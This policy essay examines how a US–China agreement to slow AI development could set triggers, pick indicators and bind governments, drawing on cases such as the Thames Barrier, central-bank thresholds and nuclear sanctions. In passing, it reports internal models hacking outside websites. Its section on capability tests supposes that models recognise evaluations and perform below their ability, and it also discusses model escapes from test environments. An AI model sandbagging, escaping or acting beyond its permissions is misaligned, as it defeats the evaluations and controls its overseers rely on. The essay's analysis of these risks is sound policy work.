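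The White House finished its AI review rules in August but kept them secret. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most of the companies that had read them were large. The rules were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the rules covered. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the rules exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese open-weight models therefore face fewer restrictions in the United States than the leading American models. The think tank also sees the change in policy as a sign to Beijing that Washington is willing to act.

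However, controlling who may use a finished model doesn't slow the building of the next one. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked outside websites. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still ruled out a pause, saying that China wouldn't pause. The administration had acted quickly when the burden fell mostly on a few companies and their customers, but refused to pause when it feared losing the country's lead. A government biased against slowing down would behave this way, but so would an unbiased one that thought a pause was a mistake.

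### How well experts change their minds

Discretion depends on people revising their views when the evidence changes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than those of simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

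For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked experts how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then calculate how far each expert should change position once the outcome was known. Suppose an official is 70 percent sure that racing is safe. She puts the chance of a serious loss of control over an AI system within a year at 20 percent if she is right and 80 percent if she is wrong. If it happens, her confidence should fall to (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37 percent.

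Experts whose forecasts failed usually revised their beliefs much less than their own earlier answers required. They argued that the predicted outcome had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that some outside shock had interfered. Tetlock accepted that such defenses are sometimes correct, but experts relied on them much more when they had been wrong than when they had been right. Officials can easily use the same defenses in AI policy. One who trusted the safeguards can blame an escaped model on one company's poor security, and one who predicted a catastrophe can say that it will still happen.

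*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared human judgment with a formula or other fixed procedure for making predictions about health and human behavior, such as medical diagnoses. The fixed procedures were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and people did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. More experienced judges didn't do better against the formulas.

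According to a 1996 review by Grove and the psychologist Paul Meehl, in the few studies where people predicted better than a formula, they had often seen information that the formula lacked. This supports the main argument for discretion, which is that people can consider facts a fixed rule leaves out. Decades earlier, Meehl had given the famous example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the movies tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But people tend to see exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reported that when clinicians were free to overrule a formula, they introduced more errors than they corrected. A president who may set aside a slowdown whenever the situation looks exceptional could easily make the same mistake.

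These studies are harder to apply to a decision that a government makes only once. Uniqueness doesn't by itself favor judgment, since anyone would still prefer the method with the better odds. But researchers usually build such formulas from many earlier cases with known outcomes, and there are no earlier cases of AI taking over AI research for either researchers or officials to learn from. The studies also measured how accurately people and formulas predicted, whereas a government must decide how much a false alarm matters compared with a miss. A government that wanted a trigger would therefore have to rely on judgment to write it.

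## Setting the threshold: indicators, errors and gaming

That judgment can at least follow a method, one that planners of airports and flood defenses have developed for problems where experts can't agree on the odds. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) proposed triggers for contingency plans, along with limits beyond which officials should rethink the whole policy. Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave outlined the method in 2001. In the version described in *Adapt or Perish* (Walker 2015), planners start with a plan's assumptions and signposts, as in assumption-based planning. They then set a critical level for each signpost and prepare the responses in advance, which can mean finishing engineering designs or arranging funding and political support.

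### Working back from failure

The critical level depends on the conditions under which the current policy stops meeting its objectives. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) calls these conditions an adaptation tipping point. The date a policy reaches that point, its "sell-by date", depends on how fast the world changes. In the paper's Dutch example, the existing way of supplying fresh water would last about 30 years, and small improvements would add about 10. Newer model results then raised the 30-year estimate to about 50. Haasnoot and colleagues think a sell-by date only needs to be roughly right, but nobody can find one if politicians keep the objective vague, as they sometimes do.

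A government has to act before the sell-by date, because most responses take time. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explains how Thames Estuary 2100, the plan that protects London from tidal floods, allows for this. The planners chose indicators, such as sea level and the number of times a year that the Thames Barrier closes. For each, they found the level at which the existing defenses would no longer be enough, and estimated how long it would take to plan and build something better. They projected when the indicator would reach that level, then subtracted the planning and building time to get a "decision point". Because the indicator might rise faster than expected, they moved the decision point earlier.

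Each closure wears out the Thames Barrier a little and leaves less time for maintenance, so the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) sets a limit of 50 closures a year on average (the 2008 paper had assumed 70). On current projections, London needs an upgraded or new barrier by 2070. Even experienced flood planners underestimated how long the response would take. The original plan gave the government until 2050 to choose a barrier. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* kept the 2070 date but moved the deadline for that choice to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also raised the planning time for defenses downstream of the Barrier from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

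London had time to adjust to the correction because the sea rises slowly. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every 5 years and updates the plan every 10, according to its publication *Taking an adaptive approach*. A government with an AI trigger would have far less time to discover a mistake.

### How early an AI trigger has to be

Suppose the United States can't slow down safely until it has ways to verify that China is slowing down too, and that these take 18 months to build. If the indicator grows at a steady rate, the trigger has to sit at

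danger level × 2^(−L/T)

where L is the time the response needs and T is the time in which the indicator doubles. IFP reports that the length of the software tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every 7 months. With that doubling time, the trigger belongs at about one sixth of the danger level. If the indicator doubles every 4 months, it belongs at about one twenty-third.

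Suppose the danger begins when AI can do projects that take a skilled person 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. If the doubling time is 7 months, the government would have to act when AI can do 168-hour projects, about a month's work. If the doubling time is 4 months, the government would have to act at 44 hours, about a week's work.

The table shows where to set the trigger, as a percentage of the danger level, for several response times. The last row adds 6 months to the 18-month response time, because a government that checks only twice a year could notice up to 6 months late that the indicator has crossed the trigger.

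| Time needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 35% |
| 18 months | 17% | 4% |
| 24 months | 9% | 2% |

Preparation lets a government wait longer before acting. If it had already built most of its verification system and needed only 6 months to finish, it could wait until the indicator reached about half the danger level, and it would know much more by then.

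A wrong guess about the doubling time can make the trigger fire too late. If the government sets the trigger assuming that the indicator doubles every 7 months, but it actually doubles every 4, the indicator reaches the danger level about 10 months after the trigger fires. The verification system is then still nearly 8 months from completion, and by the time it is ready, the indicator is at almost four times the danger level.

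The American promise to slow down "once AI does most AI research" leaves no lead time. If the research becomes dangerous at that point, the promise takes effect 18 months too late. The formula doesn't fit this indicator well, because a share can't keep doubling once it nears 100 percent. The government would have to count back from a forecast date, and forecasts vary a lot. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, and statements from leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation by 2028. Counting back 18 months from 2028 gives a decision point between mid-2026 and mid-2027, which may already have passed.

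An earlier trigger produces more false alarms, because progress may stall before it reaches the danger level. False alarms do less harm if the first response is small. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), on flooding in New Zealand, separates a signal, which gives early warning, from the trigger that starts the change of course. An AI plan could start building verification tools at a low level of the indicator and save the slowdown for a higher one. A false alarm at the low level would then waste some engineering work without reducing the American lead.

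### What to watch

Sea level is close to an ideal indicator. Anyone can measure it, it changes gradually, and nobody can lower the reading to delay paying for a flood wall. Even on the Thames, other indicators are harder to interpret. The Environment Agency's 2021 review found that river flows were rising, but the agency couldn't easily tell whether the increase was lasting or due to chance. Haasnoot and colleagues note that gradual trends are easier to detect than changes in extremes. Each candidate for an AI trigger lacks at least one of sea level's advantages.

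**Training compute** is the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is the earliest indicator, because a developer has to plan it before the model exists. It is also the easiest for outsiders to estimate, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation.

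But compute is only an input, and developers keep getting better performance from the same amount of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a fixed limit would allow a model that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. Training compute is also a poor indicator of whether a company has started using its finished models for research.

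**Capability tests** come closer to measuring the danger itself. Anyone can test a public model, but the models that would be doing AI research are the ones a developer uses internally, and only the developer and the evaluators it admits can test those. A hard test also stops distinguishing strong models from weak ones once most models pass it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Karnofsky's limit evals are meant for that stage. He thinks that if a model does well even on those, developers should act as if it may have the dangerous capability.

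A model may also respond differently because it is being tested. Recent models sometimes produce text stating that they may be in a test. That alone doesn't prove that a model changed its answers, but a model that can recognize a test could perform below its ability, and its visible reasoning might not show this. A low score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model that can't recognize tests.

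**The speed of AI research** is the indicator closest to the running example, and people have read it in conflicting ways. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. In November, Epoch AI reported that a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, had beaten the earlier trend. The same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range around that estimate is about 1.3 to 3 times.

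These findings don't all contradict one another, since they cover different dates and METR could see internal evidence. But officials applying a trigger need one answer on a particular day. In August, an official who wanted a slowdown could have cited Anthropic's trend, and one who didn't could have cited Epoch AI's. The right trigger point also varies widely across METR's range. Suppose a response takes 18 months and a 7-month doubling time shortens in proportion to the speedup. The trigger would then belong at one tenth of the danger level if progress were 1.3 times as fast, one thirty-fifth if it were twice as fast, and less than one two-hundredth if it were three times as fast.

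Only the companies can see most of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese official would have to take METR's conclusion on trust. There is also no agreed method for measuring how far AI is improving itself. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop such measures. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the center would develop them with the companies whose progress it would be measuring.

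**Incidents**, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from its test environment, are hard to dismiss as artifacts of a test, but they may come too late, and someone has to recognize them. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado compared the European AI Act and California's SB 53 with their own criteria for calling in other countries. They found that waiting for confirmed harm will often mean missing the chance to prevent it, because a developer who sees a model's weights being stolen can't see what the thief does next. They propose that theft, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction should trigger an alert before anyone confirms harm.

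Some incidents never appear in a company's records. Gomez and Machado found state-run influence campaigns that only intelligence agencies and journalists had detected. Definitions can also take years to agree on. According to Khan, the United States passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022 but still had no settled definition of such an incident four years later.

### Two central banks and the unemployment rate

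Choosing a familiar statistic may not avoid these problems. Two central banks that chose one after the financial crisis had to replace their thresholds within 15 months.

In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment, then a little under 8 percent, stayed above 6.5 percent. This applied only if its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead was no more than half a point above its 2 percent goal and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained steady. The Fed described the new threshold as consistent with its earlier guidance that rates would stay low until at least the middle of 2015.

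The Bank of England followed in August 2013 under its new governor, Mark Carney. It said it would not raise its interest rate above 0.5 percent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 percent, fell to 7 percent. It reserved the right to drop the promise if it expected inflation of 2.5 percent or more in 18 to 24 months, if inflation expectations became unsteady, or if low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators couldn't contain. It expected unemployment to take about three years to reach the threshold.

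Unemployment fell much faster than either bank had forecast. By January 2014 the British rate was 7.1 percent, and in February the Bank replaced the threshold with guidance based on its estimate of spare capacity in the whole economy. The published rate fell below 7 percent in April, eight months after the promise. The Fed dropped its threshold in March 2014, when the US rate was 6.7 percent, in favor of "a wide range of information" about jobs, inflation and finance. A month later the US rate was below 6.5 percent.

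The banks had chosen unemployment because it usually indicates how much an economy can grow without causing inflation. In Britain, output per worker was weaker than the Bank had expected, so firms hired more people for a given amount of growth. In the United States, unemployment fell partly because some people stopped looking for work and were no longer counted as unemployed. The statistic was accurate in both countries, but it had become a poorer guide to how much room the economy had to grow. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent, and the Bank of England in November 2017, when it was a little over 4 percent.

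Both banks kept their word. They had promised not to raise rates before the threshold was reached, and had said that reaching it wouldn't automatically cause an increase. This combined a firm promise before the threshold with a reassessment once it was reached. The promise may well have been useful while it lasted, because borrowers could expect rates to stay low even as growth returned.

A threshold for AI research could mislead in the same way. Companies might hand over half of their research tasks to AI much sooner than anyone forecast, but those might be the routine half. A president would then have a good reason to replace the threshold. But when the central banks replaced theirs, they extended a policy the public had been told to expect. Dropping a slowdown would reverse such a policy, and Beijing would have trouble telling an honest correction from an excuse.

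### What concealment does to a rule

Unlike the unemployment rate, which nobody was trying to hide, an AI indicator might be wrong because a company tests its models halfheartedly, a government hides a program, or a model performs below its ability. The earlier invented example, in which a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the best rule is to slow down when the score exceeds −0.42, can show how much such errors matter.

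Suppose concealment lowers every score by 1.0 and the people who wrote the rule don't know it. The rule now misses 34 percent of real dangers, up from 8 percent, while false alarms when the research is safe fall from 66 percent to 28 percent. The average loss is 2 × 0.339 + 0.8 × 0.280, or about 0.90, up from 0.69. That is worse than the 0.86 lost by a government that exaggerates the harm of false alarms fivefold, or the 0.80 lost by always slowing down.

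Concealment would do even more damage if only dangerous systems did it. Their average score would fall to that of safe systems, so the score would carry no information and the rule would lose about 1.21.

These comparisons assume that concealment fools the rule but not the officials, who might have an informant or notice that a company is behaving oddly. If the officials' evidence also falls by 1.0, an unbiased government loses about 0.82, which is still better than the rule, but the government with the fivefold bias loses about 1.53, which is much worse. Concealment therefore favors judgment only when officials have evidence that the concealing party can't hide, or aren't very biased.

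If the amount of concealment were known and constant, it would do no harm, because the rule's designers could lower the cutoff by 1.0 and restore the 0.69. In practice they would have to guess the amount, and it would probably change once the rule took effect.

### Stopping just short of the line

A party that knows where the threshold is can arrange its work to stay just below it without falsifying anything. A developer facing a compute limit could train two models slightly under it and use them together. If the slowdown began when AI did most AI research, a company could have an engineer approve every experiment that AI proposed, and report that people still made the choices. Rules that apply to each incident separately have a similar weakness, because many small harms can add up without any one being severe enough to trigger the rule. Gomez and Machado suggest assessing related incidents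 together.

Stopping short of a threshold can also mean that the threshold is working. In September 2012 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran must not be allowed to finish enriching enough medium-grade uranium for a first bomb, which analysts put at roughly 240 kilograms. Over the following year Iran kept its stockpile below that amount, partly by converting some of the uranium into material for reactor fuel. But it also installed faster centrifuges, so Israel would have had less warning if Iran had decided to cross the line.

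An AI developer could do the same by keeping the automated share of its research just under half while it bought chips and finished the tools to automate the rest. The indicator would look stable and then jump. A trigger that depends on 18 months of warning would be useless against this, so whoever monitors the threshold would also have to monitor how quickly a developer could cross it. Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to game, but then companies and rivals couldn't plan around the promise, which is much of the reason to make one.

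Using several indicators can help, depending on how the rule combines them. Suppose the government has two indicators, each as informative as the one in the example, with unrelated errors. It could average them and choose the best cutoff for the average. Or it could keep the cutoff of −0.42 for each and slow down when at least one indicator crosses it, or only when both do. The table gives the average loss for each rule, without concealment and when concealment lowers one indicator by 1.0.

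| Rule | Both honest | One concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Either one is enough | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both must cross | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Averaging the two indicators works well in both cases, performing as well as a single honest indicator even when one is concealed. Requiring both to cross the threshold lets anyone who can hide one indicator block the slowdown, though the rule would naturally appeal to officials who worry about false alarms. A rule that requires only one to cross is hard to game but triggers too often, so some concealment improves its performance here.

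Averaging indicators helps less when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, using two indicators that no one has manipulated gives a loss of about 0.67, barely better than using one indicator. Errors in test scores, research speed and internal incident reports would probably be correlated, because a company that wanted to look less advanced could understate all of them. A government would learn more from indicators that different people control, such as electricity use at data centers, tests run by outside evaluators, and reports from the victims of incidents.

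## Devices that can bind a state

A government that has chosen a good indicator and threshold may still not act on them, so it also needs a device that makes the promised response hard to avoid. The table lists six such devices in the conventional order, from weakest to strongest, and shows what it would take for the United States to get out of each. "Audience cost" means the political damage a leader suffers for making a public commitment and then backing down.

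| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's statement | The president or a successor | At once | Audience cost |
| Executive order | The president or a successor | At once, with a signature | Little more than for a statement |
| Statute that acts automatically | Congress, with the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses | Weeks if few object, otherwise years or never | Opponents can block the change or demand something in return |
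| Treaty clause | In practice, the president | Often six months or a year after giving notice | The other parties may drop their own limits |
| Delegation to another body | Whoever created the body, or a president who ignores it | Depends on the body's charter | A legal fight or a breach with the other members |
| Capacity built or money spent in advance | Nobody can recover the money, but a government can leave what it built unused | At once | The value of the investment |

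An executive order directs federal agencies, but a sitting president can revoke it at any time. In October 2023 President Biden signed one that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order, including its reporting threshold, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

A president can leave a treaty more easily than its place in the table suggests. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't mention leaving one, and presidents have left treaties on their own authority. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would quit the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect the following June. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding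 who has the power to end a treaty. Congress can try to restrict withdrawal by statute, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate.

Delegation works only if the body is independent of the government it is supposed to restrain. Congress could let a commission declare that AI does most AI research, but in 2025 Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions without the cause the law required. An international body may be no more independent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would be small so that it could change the agreement quickly, which would leave the two governments in charge of their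 own limits.

Spending money in advance binds a state less than it appears to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It distinguishes costs that a state bears whatever it does later from costs that it can recover by keeping its word.

Suppose racing past the threshold is worth 10 units more to a government than slowing down (the numbers are invented). If it has already spent 4 units on a gesture of good faith, that money is gone either way, so racing is still 10 units better. If it has instead put 4 units in escrow and gets them back only by slowing down, racing is 6 units better. Slowing down becomes the better choice only if the deposit exceeds 10 units. Patell and Guest doubt that a deposit could be large enough if leaders expected AI to bring them lasting dominance,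 and a sum that looks huge today might look trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

Spending helps more when it changes what slowing down achieves. If the 4 units buy equipment that can verify a Chinese slowdown, and a verified slowdown is worth 12 units to the United States, then slowing down is better by 2 units. Keeping the promise then no longer goes against the government's interests.

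### India and Pakistan, 1998

The Glenn Amendment was about as automatic as a US foreign policy law can be. Once the president determined that a country other than the five recognized nuclear powers had exploded a nuclear device, he had to cut off most aid, arms sales, government credit, American bank loans to that country's government, and some exports. Grimmett (2001) explains in *Nuclear Sanctions* that the president could delay the sanctions once, for 30 days of congressional session, but couldn't waive them on his own. The law had no procedure for ending them.

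India announced nuclear tests on May 11 and 13, 1998. President Clinton made the determination on May 13, without using the delay. Pakistan could see what had happened to India but still announced its own tests on May 28 and 30, and Clinton sanctioned it on May 30. Nobody had used the law before, and agencies took until June 18 to announce how they would carry it out.

By then American wheat farmers were worried, because Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of US white wheat and the sanctions blocked the credit that financed its purchases. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, the Senate skipped its usual committee review and voted 98–0 to exempt farm credit for a year. The exemption became law on July 14, the day before bidding closed on a Pakistani tender for 365,000 metric tons of wheat.

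Glenn had kept a broader waiver out of that bill by threatening a filibuster. The Senate adopted one days later, while he was away training for a space shuttle flight. In October Congress let the president waive many of the sanctions for a year, and in October 1999 it let him waive all of them indefinitely. The 1999 law also let him waive older penalties on Pakistan's nuclear program. According to the Arms Control Association, this left Pakistan in a better position under US nonproliferation law than at any time since 1990. President Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan on September 22, 2001, when he wanted their help after the September 11 attacks.

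The sanctions did not stop either country from testing or make it give up its weapons. The US International Trade Commission, which Grimmett cites, found that they had little overall effect on India's economy and a more noticeable one on Pakistan's. They may have helped in bargaining, because Clinton eased them in November 1998 after both countries made commitments about further tests. Congress gave up on punishing the earlier tests but kept a trigger, because the 1999 waivers would lapse if either country tested again.

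### The battleship limit, 1938

In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty in London that capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. Japan, the rival that most worried Britain and the United States, had walked out of the talks, so the negotiators included ways to relax the limits if countries outside the treaty didn't observe them.

The gun limit was fully automatic. Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (NavWeaps) set it at 14 inches, rising to 16 if any party to the 1922 naval treaty failed to accept the lower limit by April 1, 1937. Japan refused on March 27, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1937), and the limit rose without any further decision.

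The tonnage limit had an "escalator clause", Article 25. If a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. A party that planned to do so had to tell the others what it planned and why, then consult them. After three months it could build.

Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. The ship would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18.1-inch guns, but Japan kept the design secret and in February 1938 refused to tell the United States what it was building. In a telegram to the embassy in London, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1938) acknowledged that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded its limits. The United States preferred to use a different article but later agreed to Article 25. Hull suggested justifying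 its use on the grounds that Japan's silence left the parties no choice but to accept the reports of oversized ships.

This let them act without observing whether Japan had crossed the threshold. The reports were right about the size of Japan's ships. An AI treaty could similarly count a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign that a country has crossed the threshold. That would make concealment less rewarding, though a country might also refuse inspectors to protect military or commercial secrets.

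By April 1 the US decision to invoke the clause was public. France would invoke it only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, an April newspaper report. The United States wanted no new limit, while the British argued that even a high one was better than none, according to a telegram from the US ambassador, Joseph Kennedy. On June 30 Britain, France and the United States settled on 45,000 tons, which Hansard (1938) describes as more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on. Britain added that for the present it would build nothing above 40,000 tons.

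The clause thus let the parties respond to Japan without abandoning all limits. It had no visible effect on Japan, which was already building the *Yamato*, a ship far over even the new limit. Japanese naval circles still blamed the United States. According to the report in Papers Past, they said Japan would have to build bigger ships if others went over 35,000 tons. A country that had already broken a limit could therefore use other countries' response as an excuse.

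### UN sanctions on Iran, 2025

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new ones. Under the "snapback" procedure in Resolution 2231, the Council would instead vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto could not block their return.

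A country in the deal could take a complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it. If that failed, the country could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran (Security Council Report, 2025). The Council then had to vote on a resolution to continue lifting the sanctions, and the old sanctions returned unless it adopted one within 30 days of the notice. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and no other member could block their return.

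The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after Trump left the deal. The remaining members argued that Washington had lost its right to use the procedure by leaving, and the UN secretary-general declined to act. President Biden dropped the claim in February 2021.

France, Germany and Britain had more success. They notified the Council on August 28, 2025, less than two months before the procedure was due to expire. They had offered to extend it if Iran resumed negotiations, cooperated with inspectors and addressed concerns about its enriched uranium. On September 19, 4 of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, with 9 against and 2 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Relief needed 9 votes, so it failed without a veto. On September 26, Russia and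 China failed to win a six-month delay, and the sanctions came back into force the next day.

The procedure worked exactly as designed once a government started it, but by then inspectors had been reporting violations for six years. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent, and its stockpile was nearly 50 times what the deal allowed, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). The approaching expiry date probably did more to force a decision than any particular violation.

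The restored sanctions are formally hard to remove because any permanent member can now veto a resolution to lift them. But China and Russia deny that the procedure was valid and were still disputing it in the Council in September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Even if no state can veto a legal device, states still have to enforce it.

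Iran didn't return to the limits. It moved to suspend a recent agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the Council for noncompliance. U.S. and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 make it hard to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

### What automatic responses achieved

In all of these cases the response took effect, sometimes within days, but none of the targets reversed the conduct that triggered it. These cases probably make triggers look less effective than they are, because a threat that successfully deters a government is never carried out. If the Glenn Amendment discouraged another government from testing a bomb, that success wouldn't appear among these cases.

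A US promise to slow down also has a different target, since it is mainly meant to change American conduct. It could therefore reduce the danger from American systems even if China did nothing in return. The bigger worry is that Congress would undo it. Of the three cases, the Glenn Amendment is the closest match because it alone imposed obvious costs on American voters. Wheat farmers got their exemption about six weeks after the sanctions on Pakistan. AI companies, their investors and the places that host their data centers have much more money at stake. A law ordering a slowdown might work as written for a month or two before Congress added exceptions, starting with whichever companies could show the most immediate losses.

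### What binds an American president

A statute is the firmest domestic constraint, because many of the powers a president uses in foreign affairs come from Congress. Grimmett notes that these include powers over foreign aid and arms export licenses, and that where Congress has used its own constitutional powers, a president can't override it by claiming independent authority. In the classic case, in 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within eight weeks.

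If a law said that permits for the largest training runs lapse once AI does most AI research, a president couldn't lawfully keep issuing them. But someone would have to determine that AI had reached that point. The Glenn Amendment let the president determine whether a country had tested a nuclear device, which mattered little because India and Pakistan announced their tests. Presidents have used such determinations to evade other laws, and the share of research done by AI is much easier to dispute than a nuclear explosion.

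Courts might also help opponents of a slowdown more than its supporters. A company that loses a permit can easily show a judge that the law has harmed it. But a citizen who fears a future catastrophe would struggle to show the concrete, imminent injury that federal courts require, so they might not be able to sue a president who failed to act.

The government also can't spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so Congress could stop a federal AI project by withholding funds. But private companies pay for most AI development, and spending limits usually last only a year unless Congress renews them.

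Congress can do less to enforce negotiation than any other part of the promise. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials anyway. Congress's auditors concluded that this broke the law, but Justice Department lawyers had advised that Congress couldn't restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. Congress would probably find it even harder to make an unwilling president negotiate seriously. It could order American companies to slow down, but it couldn't ensure that the slowdown was negotiated with China.

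Executive orders and nonbinding accords leave a president free to change course. The Obama administration treated the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment and never sent it to the Senate as a treaty. Trump ended American participation in May 2018 with a memorandum. Chinese officials have good reason to remember the withdrawal, since China was a party to the deal.

### What could bind the Chinese leadership

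China has a constitution, a legislature and courts, but the Communist Party controls all of them. Courts can't strike down laws, and the power to interpret the constitution belongs to a committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature. In February 2018 the party published a proposal to remove the constitution's two-term limit on the presidency. Two weeks later the legislature approved it by 2,958 votes to 2. Because the party could so easily remove a constitutional limit on its own leader, a law committing China to slower AI development wouldn't reassure Washington much.

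A treaty wouldn't necessarily bind Beijing either. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong's future a historical document with no practical significance. The United States has also rejected outside judgments, including the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling against it over Nicaragua. Neither country accepts the authority of any court that could make it keep a promise about AI.

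One advantage of the party's control for a mutual slowdown is that Chinese leaders can impose decisions on companies quickly. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Beijing could therefore carry out a promise more easily than Washington, where companies can sue and lobby Congress, but it could also abandon one more easily.

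American elections create a different weakness. Patell and Guest point out that a promise may be credible from today's leaders and still fail because the leaders, or their aims, change. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after a change of president, and it will have a new president again by January 2029 at the latest. China's leadership changes less often, but its leader can change his mind, and nobody in the system can readily stop him.

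The asymmetry rules out some bargains. Washington would be unwise to pass a strict law in return for a Chinese one, because the Chinese law would give it much less protection. But arms control has worked without independent courts on both sides. The Soviet Communist Party, like China's, controlled the courts and legislature. Yet under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles by 1991, more than twice as many as the United States. Each country had inspectors at the other's sites, and each could stop destroying its own missiles if the other cheated.

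Mutual AI triggers could work in a similar way, with each government slowing down in steps that the other can check and match. Such a bargain relies on the threat of resuming the race. That threat no longer deters a side that can gain a decisive lead before the other notices, which automated AI research might make possible. The steps would therefore have to begin early, while the other side could still catch up with a violator, and inspectors would need access to the chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips inside them. These controls would restrain both countries equally, whatever their courts could do, but either government could still expel the inspectors. The other would then have to decide how to respond before it lost the race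 for lack of monitoring.

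## Public and private commitments: what a rival learns

An American law could bind a president tightly and still have no influence on Chinese leaders if they didn't know about it or didn't believe it would hold. A promise changes a rival's beliefs only if a government that intends to keep it is more likely to make it than one that doesn't.

Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 40 percent chance that Washington would slow down once AI does most AI research. If every administration would promise to slow down, whether or not it was sincere, hearing the promise leaves their estimate at 40 percent. If a sincere administration would always make the promise and an insincere one would make it half the time, their estimate rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 percent. If an insincere one would make it only one time in ten, their estimate rises to 87 percent.

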